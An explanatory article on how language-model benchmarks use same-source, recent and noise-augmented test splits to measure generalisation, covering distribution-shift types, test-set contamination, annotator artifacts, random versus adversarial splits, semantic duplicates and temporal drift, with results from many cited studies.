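# Same-source, recent and noisy test sets: how benchmarks use distribution shift to test generalisation in language models

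## Training data, test data and distribution shift

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It can answer questions, translate or write code by repeatedly choosing likely continuations. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is useful mostly as evidence of how a model will perform on other material, such as the questions users will ask next month, in their own words and with their own spelling mistakes.

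Some benchmark designers divide their test data into parts, called test splits, and report a separate score for each. One split may contain items from the same source as the training data, another items newer than the training data, and another items with errors or irrelevant text added. The conclusions each score can support depend on how the items in that split differ from the training data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and testing

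Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) note in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that developers often reuse real prompts from earlier users in fine-tuning. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its training cutoff.

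Testing does not change the model's parameters. The tester gives the model a question, sometimes preceded by a few solved examples, and a person or a program marks the answer. The test items should be held out, meaning absent from the training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the reason with a program that stores every training item with its answer. The program would score perfectly on those items but could only guess at any other. The traditional method is to shuffle one collection of items, train on most of it and test on the rest.

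### The assumption of identical distribution

Each example pairs an input x, such as a question, with its right answer y. The classical argument for held-out testing assumes that every pair (x, y), in training and testing alike, comes from one probability distribution D, and that no draw affects any other. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Randomly splitting a single collection is meant to ensure this. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) sets out the classical argument before criticising it.

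The true error rate ε of a finished model f is the probability that it gets an item drawn from D wrong. Its test error is the average of n results, each counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each result has the expected value ε, so their average does too, which makes the test error an unbiased estimate of ε. A particular test set may by chance be too easy or too hard, but there is no systematic tendency in either direction.

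If the test items are drawn independently, the standard deviation of the test error is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), where ε is the model's true error rate and n is the number of items. This is at most √(0.25/n), or one percentage point with 2,500 items and half a point with 10,000. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions (*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), so the standard deviation from sampling error alone is at most about 0.4 points. The formula also assumes that the model f was fixed before anyone looked at the test results. Developers who revise a model after seeing its test score carry information from the test set into the next version, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

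A model may pick up accidental regularities in its training data, for example that questions whose answer is "no" tend to be longer. Under the i.i.d. assumption, as Sculley and colleagues explain, every correlation that held in training reappears in testing, so the score is a valid estimate of performance on D only, even for a model that relies on question length. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), generalisation in the classical sense means doing well on more data from the same source, and gives no reason to expect success on data from another. Researchers have since found many models whose scores on random splits overstate how well they do elsewhere.

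The assumption is even harder to justify for language models, because testers often do not know what was in the pretraining text, which may include the test itself. Leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Sculley and colleagues use "leakage" more broadly, for anything in the construction of a test that lets a model cheat. They conclude that the i.i.d. framework is broken beyond repair for generative models, and that testers should look for items unlike anything in the training data. That is a reasonable goal for a test of novel problem-solving. The same-source score is still useful, but as a reference point rather than a forecast of general performance.

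### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the population that the training data came from and the population that the test data came from. The usual way to sort such differences starts from a rule of probability:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) gives the frequency of each input, and p(y|x) the probability of each answer once the input is known. Either factor can change.

In covariate shift, only p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) For example, a model might learn to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of kitchen equipment and then be tested on reviews of headphones. The vocabulary is different, but "I sent it back after a day" is still unfavourable.

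Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of each answer, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a shop sorts its email into complaints and enquiries. After a bad week of deliveries, complaints rise from 10% of the mail to 60%, but they read the same as before. If a message such as "Please call me about my order" makes up the same share of complaints as of enquiries, the probability that it is a complaint also rises from 10% to 60%. So p(y|x) changes too, but only because the proportions of the classes changed.

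p(y|x) can also change, which most authors call concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. A model cannot tell which is meant from the sentence alone, because the sentence doesn't name the product. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, deals with shifts of this kind, in variables that a model cannot recover from the text, and warns that they can compromise evaluation. Hupkes and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to add the missing information to the input so that "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" become two inputs with stable answers.

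The names are not settled, so a reader who meets "label shift" has to check the formula to see what it means. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "label shift" and "concept shift" as above. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels with no change in the distribution of inputs, which is possible only if p(y|x) has changed. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the mascara case.

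### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes and colleagues introduced the GenBench taxonomy, which classifies tests of generalisation in language processing along five axes, including the type of shift. They applied it to 619 experiments from 449 papers, and a later version of their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023). The table lists the taxonomy's terms beside the more common ones.

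| What differs between training and test data | Common name | GenBench name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | i.i.d. | no shift |
| The inputs only | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| The share of each answer, with the inputs typical of each answer unchanged | label shift | no category of its own |
| The right answers to given inputs, with the inputs unchanged | concept shift | label shift |
| The inputs and the right answers to given inputs | – | full shift |

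Two further categories describe experiments rather than distributions. "Multiple shifts" covers studies with more than one shift, for instance one between pretraining and fine-tuning data and another between fine-tuning and test data. "Assumed shift" covers studies in which researchers assume that the test data differs from the training data, without checking or citing earlier work that did. Often they cannot check, and Hupkes and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, some designed to measure generalisation, on which researchers tested models whose training data was not public.

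This category matters for any benchmark that labels a split as "shifted". Seegmiller and Preum make the same complaint about earlier tests of robustness and propose to measure the shift. They compare samples of 1,000 user prompts using several measures, including MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two collections of text, with values near 0 meaning little overlap. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. Both pairs would count as "out of distribution", but the prompts from different places overlap far less.

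### Where the three splits belong

In a same-source (or homogeneous) split, the designers gather the test items from the same source and by the same procedure as the training data, intending no distribution shift. The split tests whether the model has learned the task as it appears in this source or only the particular items it was trained on. Whether there is a shift depends on which training data the designers mean. Exam questions may match a fine-tuning set of exam questions exactly and still look very little like the web pages used in pretraining. For a model that was never fine-tuned on data from the benchmark's own source, "same-source" may be only an assumption, just as a shift can be.

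An up-to-date split, or recent split, consists of items created after the tested model's training data was collected. In the GenBench notation, τ is a property of each item, here its creation date. Items with τ up to the cutoff c belong to the training side, and items with τ later than c belong to the test side. Because the cutoff depends on the model, the same questions can be recent for one model and old for its successor.

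When test data is newer than training data, the inputs differ because people write about new things in new words. *Mind the Gap* (2021) emphasises that text is not i.i.d. over time. Whether the right answers also change depends on the item. An algebra problem written last week has the same answer it would have had ten years ago, so a split of new algebra problems is at most a covariate shift. The answer to "Who is the mayor of London?" can change after an election, even though the wording of the question stays the same. A split that mixes both kinds of item is a full shift, and a low score on it could reflect either weak skill or old knowledge. Some new items fit neither description. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when training and test data cover different ranges of inputs. For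 example, a question about a product launched after the cutoff had zero probability of occurring in the training data, so there is no earlier p(y|x) to compare with the present one.

Benchmark designers use test sets of recent data to check whether a model performs as well on items whose answers it cannot have memorised, and whether its knowledge is still current.

A noise-augmented split, or noisy split, consists of items that the designers have altered with typos, rewording, irrelevant text or other disturbances that should leave the right answer unchanged. They start from a pair (x, y), turn x into a damaged version x′ and keep y. For example, "What is the captial of Australia?" still has the answer Canberra. Because only the inputs change, this is the cleanest form of covariate shift. The split tests whether the model's answers depend on features of the text that don't affect the right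 answer. The method can fail when an alteration changes the meaning of the question. Swapping two neighbouring letters can turn "Is this relationship causal?" into "Is this relationship casual?", which may have a different answer.

Adding noise to a test set may also not take a model outside its training data, because web text is full of typos. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with very large pretraining sets. Its first experiments therefore use a toy setting, in which a model is trained from scratch on short machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested on stories with one typo in each of a chosen percentage of words. This lets the experimenter know that typos are new to the model. The same can't be known for a commercial model, so a noisy split can safely be called a shift only relative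 to the clean version of the same items.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the score on a reference split minus the score on a shifted split. If a model answers 84% of same-source items correctly and 76% of recent ones, the gap is 8 percentage points. With 500 independent items in each split, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either side, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 3 to 13. (Learning theorists use the phrase for something else, the difference between a model's error on its own training sample and its error on the whole population.)

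A model may score lower on recent items because they are harder, not because of the shift. Seegmiller and Preum avoid this problem by keeping the test prompts fixed and varying the training data. They fine-tune one copy of a model on prompts from an earlier period, other users or another place, and a second copy on prompts that come from the same setting as the test prompts but do not overlap with them. Both copies answer the same test prompts, so prompt difficulty cannot explain a difference between their scores. Someone testing a finished commercial model cannot train a second copy, so they have to match the splits for difficulty in some other way.

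## Test questions from the same source as the training data

Benchmark designers usually measure a generalisation gap against a model's score on test questions from the same source as the training data. They expect this score to show how well the model performs when the questions have not changed, so that they can attribute a lower score on recent or noisy questions to the change. This comparison works only if the same-source questions resemble the training data and the model answers them by doing the task.

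### What counts as the same source

Two questions from one website may have different authors, follow different templates and date from different years. Strictly, "same source" means that the training and test questions share the same site or publication, question writers, annotators who supplied the answers, templates (if any), period and rule for choosing what to include. The simplest way to achieve this is to gather one collection and shuffle it before splitting it. Many researchers are less strict. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) count articles from a second newspaper and tweets from the day after the training tweets as "in-domain" data, because users would expect a decent model to cope with them.

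When several of these properties change together, a lower score does not show which change caused it. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) separates the effects of dataset and language. The researchers train a model on one English dataset and test it on another with English, French and Arabic parts. They attribute the drop on the English part to the change of dataset, including its standards for what is offensive, and any further drop on French or Arabic to the change of language. This assumes that changing the dataset lowers the score by the same amount in every language.

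Researchers can also measure how alike two collections are by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of items from each, an accuracy of 50% means that the classifier did no better than chance, and 100% means that it made no mistakes. Søgaard and colleagues did this for a newspaper corpus, using only the frequent words in each sentence. Their classifier separated the original test section from another section of the corpus with 64% accuracy, and separated a newly gathered sample from that same other section with 69%, so by this measure the new sample was only slightly further away. But the classifier compares only inputs, so it cannot detect whether the annotators of two collections disagree about the right answers.

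If a model was not fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training set, and the model's other training data is secret, a tester can only assume that the test items resemble the training data. The score can still serve as a baseline for comparison with scores on altered versions of the same items. But it is weak evidence about generalisation, because the tester cannot tell how many similar questions the training data contained.

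### From a high score to a learned task

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 90% of same-source items correctly. To conclude that it has learned the task, a tester needs four premises:

1. The training data did not contain the test items or close copies of them.
2. No training item gives away the answer to a particular test item in some other way, for instance by posing the same problem in different words.
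3. The model does not rely on cues that go with the right answer only in this source, such as one author's habits.
4. The source covers the task well enough that success on it amounts to success at the task.

A random split does not guarantee any of these, because correct answers count towards the score even if the model remembered them or guessed them from an author's style.

### Copies of test items

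Training and test sets often overlap, and the amount of overlap depends on whether one counts whole items or their parts. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a benchmark in which each item consists of two sentences and a condition that specifies the respect in which a model must compare them. Of the test sentences, 27.08% also occur in the training set, as do 40.75% of the conditions. Only two complete items (0.042%) occur in both sets. The correct answer can change when a repeated sentence appears with a different sentence or condition, so the larger percentages overstate how many test answers can be found in the training set.

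*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) studies language models that predict values in tables. For one dataset, on women's participation in the labour force, the researchers found all 753 test rows in the training corpus, so an accuracy of 99.6% on that dataset is not evidence of generalisation.

Designers who generate many items from a few templates can avoid such copies by keeping each family of related items on one side of the split. *KinyaMed* (2026) reports that this kind of overlap fell from 100% in the first version of its corpus to 0.0% in the second. However, the corpus has two alternative splits, and in the second version the training set of each contains everything the other holds out. Each test set is therefore fully contaminated for a model trained under the other split.

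Finding copies of test questions in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which describes a model for spoken questions, reports that 20% of the prompts in one test set and 36.35% in another had exact matches in the training data. Removing them lowered the overall score of most of the systems compared, but the paper notes that the matches are mostly short, common factual questions, which are easy anyway. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) compares 27 fine-tuned models with a common reference. Their average gain was 6.9 points on benchmarks with at least 20% text overlap with a public training corpus and 5.0 points on the others. If overlap caused the whole difference, it would account for about two points.

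### Shared authors and habits

Designers of crowdsourced benchmarks often recruit a small group of reliable workers and have each write many items. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn these workers' habits. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Adding the worker's identifier to each OpenBookQA question raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, so the worker's identity helped to predict the answer.

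They then split each dataset so that nobody who wrote test items had also written training items, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower for the five groups of unfamiliar writers. The individual figures are rough because each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions, but accuracy fell for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half of the groups.

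To check whether unfamiliar authors simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues took one prolific author at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that author's test questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not have happened if the questions were just harder. It barely changed on MNLI, which has about 400,000 items by 380 authors, so the problem seems to be worst in small datasets dominated by a few people. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found a similar pattern in questions about videos, where scores fell in nine of ten splits with a new author in the test set.

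Whole datasets also have recognisable patterns. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time and tested on that.

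Several of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is enough to get the answer. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, using the same activations. But one-sided datasets explain only part of the gap, because Fomin still found an accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt.

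Sentence patterns can mislead larger generative models in the same way. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes fine-tuning OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on synthetic data in which grammatical patterns were paired with particular subject areas. The models did well when a pattern appeared in its usual subject area and generally much worse when it appeared in a different one, which suggests they had learned to associate the pattern with the subject.

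### Random and adversarial splits

In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick found that several language-processing systems often ranked differently on random splits of a benchmark's data than on its standard split, and they recommended random splits for comparing systems. Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits make systems look better than they are. They tested systems on seven tasks using several kinds of test set, including random splits, splits that put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, and new samples from similar sources or later dates, such as Xinhua news for a system trained on the *Wall Street Journal*.

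For the adversarial condition, the researchers made the test set as different from the training set as they could. They measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another, with each point representing a sentence. Finding the most distant split is computationally infeasible, so they chose a sentence at random, put its nearest neighbours in the test set, and repeated this several times.

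Because the test sets differ in difficulty, they report most results as error reduction:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the score of a simple baseline, usually random guessing. If guessing gets 50% right and the system gets 90%, then r = 0.8, because the system makes 80% fewer errors than guessing.

| Task | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New sample |
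|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's encoding | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (size of error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

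The random split gave a better result than the new sample in all seven tasks, the length-based split in five and the adversarial split in four. The average squared difference from the new-sample result was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based ones and 0.011 for adversarial ones. The swapped-word task accounts for much of this, but the order of the three splits stays the same without it.

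Random splits also gave the wrong ranking for two versions of the part-of-speech tagger. Removing one layer lowered the tagger's score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, viewed random splits more favourably. They tested four types of model on dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as new data. They split the rest nine to one into training and evaluation words, either randomly or adversarially, and scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added divisions.

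When Liu and Dorr chose the new words at random, the average score on randomly chosen evaluation words matched the score on new words for every type of model. Adversarial evaluation sets gave scores that were too low. The match follows almost entirely from the design, since both sets of words were random samples of one dataset. It does not contradict Søgaard and colleagues, whose new samples came from other publications or later dates. When Liu and Dorr chose the new words adversarially, random splits overestimated the score by 0.15 on average and adversarial splits by 0.09, which agrees with Søgaard and colleagues' results.

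The studies disagree about which kind of split is better for choosing between models. Liu and Dorr found that the ranking of models on evaluation words held on new words slightly more often with random splits than with adversarial ones. It held in 91.5% of cases against 90.3% when the new words were random, and in 78.7% against 75.8% when they were adversarial. Models trained under random splits also scored higher on new words, probably because an adversarial split removes a whole region of the data from training. These differences are small and come from a single task, and Liu and Dorr decline to extend their conclusion to other tasks. However, their results are based on far more comparisons than the one reversed ranking in the tagging experiment.

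*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice between a random and an adversarial split depends on the purpose and that there is "no one right answer". On this evidence, a random split better estimates how a model will perform on more of the same material, while an adversarial split roughly indicates how much worse it may do on other material.

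### Three levels of novelty in one test set

Test questions from the same source as the training data can still differ in how much generalisation they require. Researchers can measure this difference in question answering over knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts that link one thing to another, such as a country to its continent. The question-answering system translates each question into a formal query. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (Jiang and Usbeck, 2022) uses three levels of generalisation that Yu Gu and colleagues had proposed for such questions.

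The query for "How many countries are on the continent of North America?" combines a counting operation with two relations, "is a kind of" and "is on the continent". The question tests i.i.d. generalisation if some training question used the same combination, perhaps about Africa. It tests compositional generalisation if the training set contained each part but never this combination, and zero-shot generalisation if at least one part never occurred in training. A program can assign the level of generalisation by comparing the parts of each test query with the training queries.

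Jiang and Usbeck applied this procedure to existing benchmarks and found very different mixtures of the three levels. In LC-QuAD, which has 5,000 questions written from templates, 43.4% of the test questions were i.i.d., 55.9% were compositional and 0.7% (seven questions) were zero-shot. In the larger LC-QuAD 2.0, 76.5% were i.i.d. A same-source score may therefore already include some generalisation to new combinations, and two such scores are hard to compare without knowing the mixture in each test set.

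Jiang and Usbeck then divided the same questions differently to get more of the harder kinds. The zero-shot share rose to 14.4% in LC-QuAD and from 7.8% to 26.8% in LC-QuAD 2.0. BART, a general language model fine-tuned for this task, did worse on the new split of LC-QuAD 2.0. TeBaQA, a system that matches questions to query templates, fell to an F1 score of zero on the new split of LC-QuAD. Jiang and Usbeck blame shared templates, which had leaked features of the test questions into the original training set. That may be part of the reason, but TeBaQA scored zero across the levels, even on familiar combinations, so it has some problem besides generalisation.

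### Semantic duplicates

Two items can pose the same problem without sharing a template or a sequence of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a different program for flattening nested lists.

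To find training passages that duplicated test problems, the researchers took 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each programming problem, they picked 100 candidates from among the closest passages in each of five training datasets. One of Google's Gemini models classified each pair as a duplicate or not, and a stronger Gemini model checked the pairs classified as duplicates.

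Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the first judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that they had labelled as not duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would almost always yield at least one false match, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

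Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for shared sequences of words. *FLUX* (2026) describes one such filter, which checked about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks and flagged 243. This low count is weak evidence that the data is clean, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that no published filter removed more than 6.5% of their duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Exact copies can also remain in the training data. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

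To measure the effect on scores, the researchers next split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for training. The researchers also tested Olmo 3 on a related control benchmark to see whether any gain extended further. The controls were detective stories for MuSR (reasoning about short narratives), science questions for ZebraLogic, and the HumanEval programming problems for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with one representative type of semantic duplicate for each benchmark.

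| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
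| | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR and tested it on the other half, which is an ordinary same-source split. Accuracy on the unseen half rose by 21 points, while the control stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation because the model improves on new items from the benchmark but not on related tasks. Training on passages that were only close in meaning to MuSR items had little effect, so familiarity with the topic does not explain the gain.

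Not every benchmark fits this pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on those of MBPP problems raised the control score by almost 12 points, which suggests that the model learned something more general about programming. The MuSR control is also weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because Olmo 3 scored close to the 24% expected from guessing, and a model that cannot do a test at all may not show an improvement on it.

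A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given test item. They put four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned three models on it. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the comparison model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, already showed a clear advantage after five passes. The number of duplicates per test item was realistic, but duplicates made up 5% of the whole training set, and pretraining on trillions of words may dilute the effect.

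### Scores inside and outside the training source

Testing a model on other sources can help show whether its same-source score reflects narrow learning. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, built HonestyBench for this purpose from ten public collections of factual questions. Five supply about 568,000 training questions and 37,904 "in-domain" test questions. The other five supply 32,805 "out-of-domain" test questions. The model learns to state, before answering, how likely it is to be right. The score is again AUC, here the percentage chance that the model gives higher confidence to a question it gets right than to one it gets wrong.

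After training on all the labelled questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.3 in-domain and 82.9 out-of-domain when each collection counts equally. Weighting the collections by size nearly removes the gap, giving 86.20 and 85.75, because PopQA makes up 43% of the out-of-domain questions and the model scored unusually high on it, at 92.11. On the other four out-of-domain collections it scored between 79.6 and 81.3, lower than on any in-domain collection.

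The change labelled "out-of-domain" is also fairly small here. Ni and colleagues note that both groups consist of free-form questions, mostly built from Wikipedia. For a harder test, they used MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Two training methods had nearly tied on both groups, but on MMLU the method that learned only from labels of right and wrong answers did worse than the one that had first learned to predict how consistently the model answers.

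Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied preference tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. In one experiment they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. They compared several training methods, including DPO and GRPO. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses. In GRPO, it writes several responses and learns from those that a separate scoring model rates above average.

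| Model | Reddit posts (% preferred) | News articles (% preferred) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| After DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| After GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

DPO was 27 points ahead of the other method on test questions from the training source, but the two were level on news. Anyone who chose between them by the same-source score would have wrongly expected DPO to do much better on news.

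Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO specialises too much in its training source. The table only weakly supports this for this model, because most of DPO's gap existed before the training and DPO improved the news score by 42 points, about as much as GRPO did. The evidence is better for a second model, OLMo-3-7B, whose gap grew from under 3 points to 31 after DPO, although an earlier stage of its training had used news summaries. A gap between two sources has to be compared with the gap before training, since one source may be harder.

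The scoring method can also hide a shift. When the researchers trained on an engineering forum and tested on a cooking forum, most gaps were small. The judge had accepted answers that treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the researchers told the judge to consider what the cooking forum would expect, the DPO model's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

### What a same-source score can support

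A low score on a same-source split is fairly easy to interpret. The kind of question has not changed, so either the training did not work or the task is too hard for the model. This makes the split a useful check before running more demanding tests.

A high score is evidence that a model will do well on more material from the same source, and sometimes that is enough. A firm that uses a model to sort its own mail need not care if the model relies on the habits of regular correspondents, as long as the same people keep writing. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the broader argument that developers can include every common task in the training data and so have less need for generalisation beyond it. They reply that evaluators should then say openly that they no longer separate training and test data, and that a model skilled at interpolating between known cases may still fail where real generalisation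 would succeed.

Leaked answers raise a model's score on same-source items, which can exaggerate the generalisation gap measured from that score. Suppose a model would get 80% of same-source items right without leaked answers, but gets 84% with them. If it scores 76% on recent items, the measured gap is 8 points instead of 4, even though the leak didn't affect its score on recent items. Designers can reduce this error by keeping all items from the same author or template on one side of the split, and by searching for semantic duplicates if the training data is public. If it isn't, many use questions written after the training cutoff.

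Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting results on a control benchmark. It should test the same kind of skill with questions from another source, and the model should score well above chance on it. If fine-tuning adds 20 points on the main benchmark and nothing on the control, the model has probably learned something specific to the main benchmark. If both scores rise, it has probably improved at the skill itself.

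## How language and facts change after training

Temporal drift is change over time in language, topics or facts that alters the data a model receives. Newer test questions may therefore differ from the training data in their wording or correct answers. They may also come from a kind of website that earlier collections did not include.

### Wording, facts and sources

New words can spread within weeks. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied comments on a German newspaper's website. In their test data, "corona" occurs 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April.

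Familiar words can also acquire new associations. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that was first popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A model trained on older papers to predict a paper's subject category from its title may therefore misclassify newer ones. The arrival of "corona" changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the new use of "neural network attack" also changes the probability of each category given the title, p(y|x).

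The correct answers to some questions change over time. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, lists "China" as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", but the answer is now India. Anyone who scores with the old key will mark an up-to-date model wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers in July 2025. The share with outdated answers ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate, because an automatic search supplied the current answers and about one in ten failed a manual check. A recent split avoids the problem at first, but its answers will also go out of date unless someone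 keeps updating them.

When a fact has changed, a language model's training data usually contains both the old answer and the new one, often with no date attached. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained models on text together with its date. This improved the models' recall of facts from the training period and made their confidence in predictions about later facts match their accuracy more closely.

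A change in what gets collected can look like a change in language. Many developers take pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2017 Common Crawl added pages within two links of the million most popular websites. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that the number of distinct hosts (roughly, websites) doubled that year in one corpus made from the archive and tripled in two others, faster than the web itself grew.

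### Training on the past and testing on the future

A time-stratified split puts everything up to a certain date in the training set and everything later in the test set. *Mind the Gap* describes an early large test of how such a split affects language models. A team at DeepMind trained two versions of a 287-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text. The first version's training text ended in September 2017. The second version, the control, had some text from 2018 and 2019 in place of some older text. The team then tested how well each version predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, which were in neither training set.

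The team measured perplexity, which is lower for a better model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The older copy did worse on all three collections:

| Collection | Control's training documents from the test period | Extra perplexity of the older copy |
|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 7.9% |
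| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 16.0% |

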